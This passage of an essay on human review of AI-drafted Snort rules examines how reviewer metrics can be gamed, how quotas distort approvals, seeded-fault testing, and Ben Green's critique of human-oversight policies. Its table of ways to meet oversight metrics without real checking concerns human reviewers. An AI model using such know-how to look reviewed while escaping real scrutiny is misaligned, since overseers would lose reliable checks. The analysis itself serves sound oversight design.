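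None of this has much support yet from real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual argument or controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. Seeded faults are still the best available test, because none of the other signs shows whether a fault stops an approval.

### When a sign becomes a target

Each sign becomes less informative once reviewers know that their manager judges them by it.

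| Target | How to meet it without checking |
|---|---|
| Override rate | Reject some rules at random |
| Time per rule | Leave the page open |
| Explanations or records opened | Click on everything |
| Written reasons | Have a language model write them |
| Agreement with an earlier judgement | Make the earlier judgement vague, or look at the AI's answer first |
| Correct predictions | Run the rule before answering |
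| Seeded faults caught | Learn what the tester's faults look like |

A quota can also make a good reviewer worse. Suppose a manager decides that a 5% override rate looks too low and demands 10%. The careful reviewer has already rejected the 50 rules that looked bad and must now reject 50 of the remaining 950, although only 10 of those 950 are faulty. If they choose at random, they catch on average about 0.5 more faulty rules and reject nearly 50 more sound ones, and $d'$ falls from 3.15 to about 2.4. The random reviewer's catch rate doubles from 5% to 10% without any gain in skill.

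An upper limit on rejections does more obvious damage. If reviewers may reject at most 2% of drafts, even a perfect reviewer can stop only 20 of the 50 faulty rules. The insurance intermediary in the Dutch regulator's draft set such a limit, without giving a number, when it told its reviewers not to side with customers too often.

Seeded faults are harder to game than the other signs because the easiest way to catch them is usually to look for faults. They stay hard to game only if the tester keeps creating new ones, ideally based on faults that reviewers have missed before. It also helps to use the results to change the procedure, such as by giving reviewers more time or better records, rather than to set pay. If the results affect bonuses, reviewers have good reason to find out which colleague plants the faults.

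### Whether to require a reviewer at all

Ben Green doubts that requiring human review protects people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and raised two objections. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask of them. Second, by assuming that people can, the policies make it seem acceptable to adopt flawed algorithms and allow vendors and agencies to blame whoever clicked "approve".

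Douer and Meyer reach a similar view by calculation. They find that a person often contributes little to the outcome even when the system assigns them an important role, so they call broad policies of keeping humans in the loop misleading. Most of the specialists who reviewed AI-drafted Snort rules would mainly blame the expert who approved a bad rule.

Green proposes moving oversight from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could go ahead only if a democratic process approved it.

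The child-welfare study is the best evidence against the claim that people can't review scores effectively, since the workers corrected many wrong ones. It doesn't justify a general requirement for human review, because it covers only one office, where people had good information and long practice. Under Green's proposal, that office could use human review, and other agencies would need similar evidence to do the same.

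*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that however well a machine tests a rule, a person must decide what the rule is for, answer for the results and be able to stop the system. A person can do all this without approving every action, and according to the paper, approving every action at high volume catches fewer errors than auditing a sample of reversible ones. This position is closer to Green's than to the policies Green criticises. But relying on audits has a legal drawback, because a decision that nobody reviews before it affects someone counts as automated, however good the audit.

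Public approval suits a welfare agency better than a SOC, which may need a new rule within hours of an attack. A company could still apply the rest of Green's remedy to the drafting system and the review procedure as a whole. Before relying on human approval, it would test its reviewers with seeded faults, and someone outside the team that built the system would decide whether the reviewers caught enough of them. If they didn't, the company would have to change the procedure, narrow what the AI may draft or stop using the AI.

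The two invented reviewers show why that test matters. At 25 minutes a rule, reviewing 1,000 rules takes about 417 hours. The careful reviewer stops 40 faulty rules, or one about every 10 hours, which is worthwhile if a faulty rule can shut down the finance department. A reviewer who spends the same hours but rejects rules at random stops one faulty rule every 167 hours and rejects 19 sound rules for each faulty one. The company would be better off without the second reviewer, but it couldn't learn this from its approval log.
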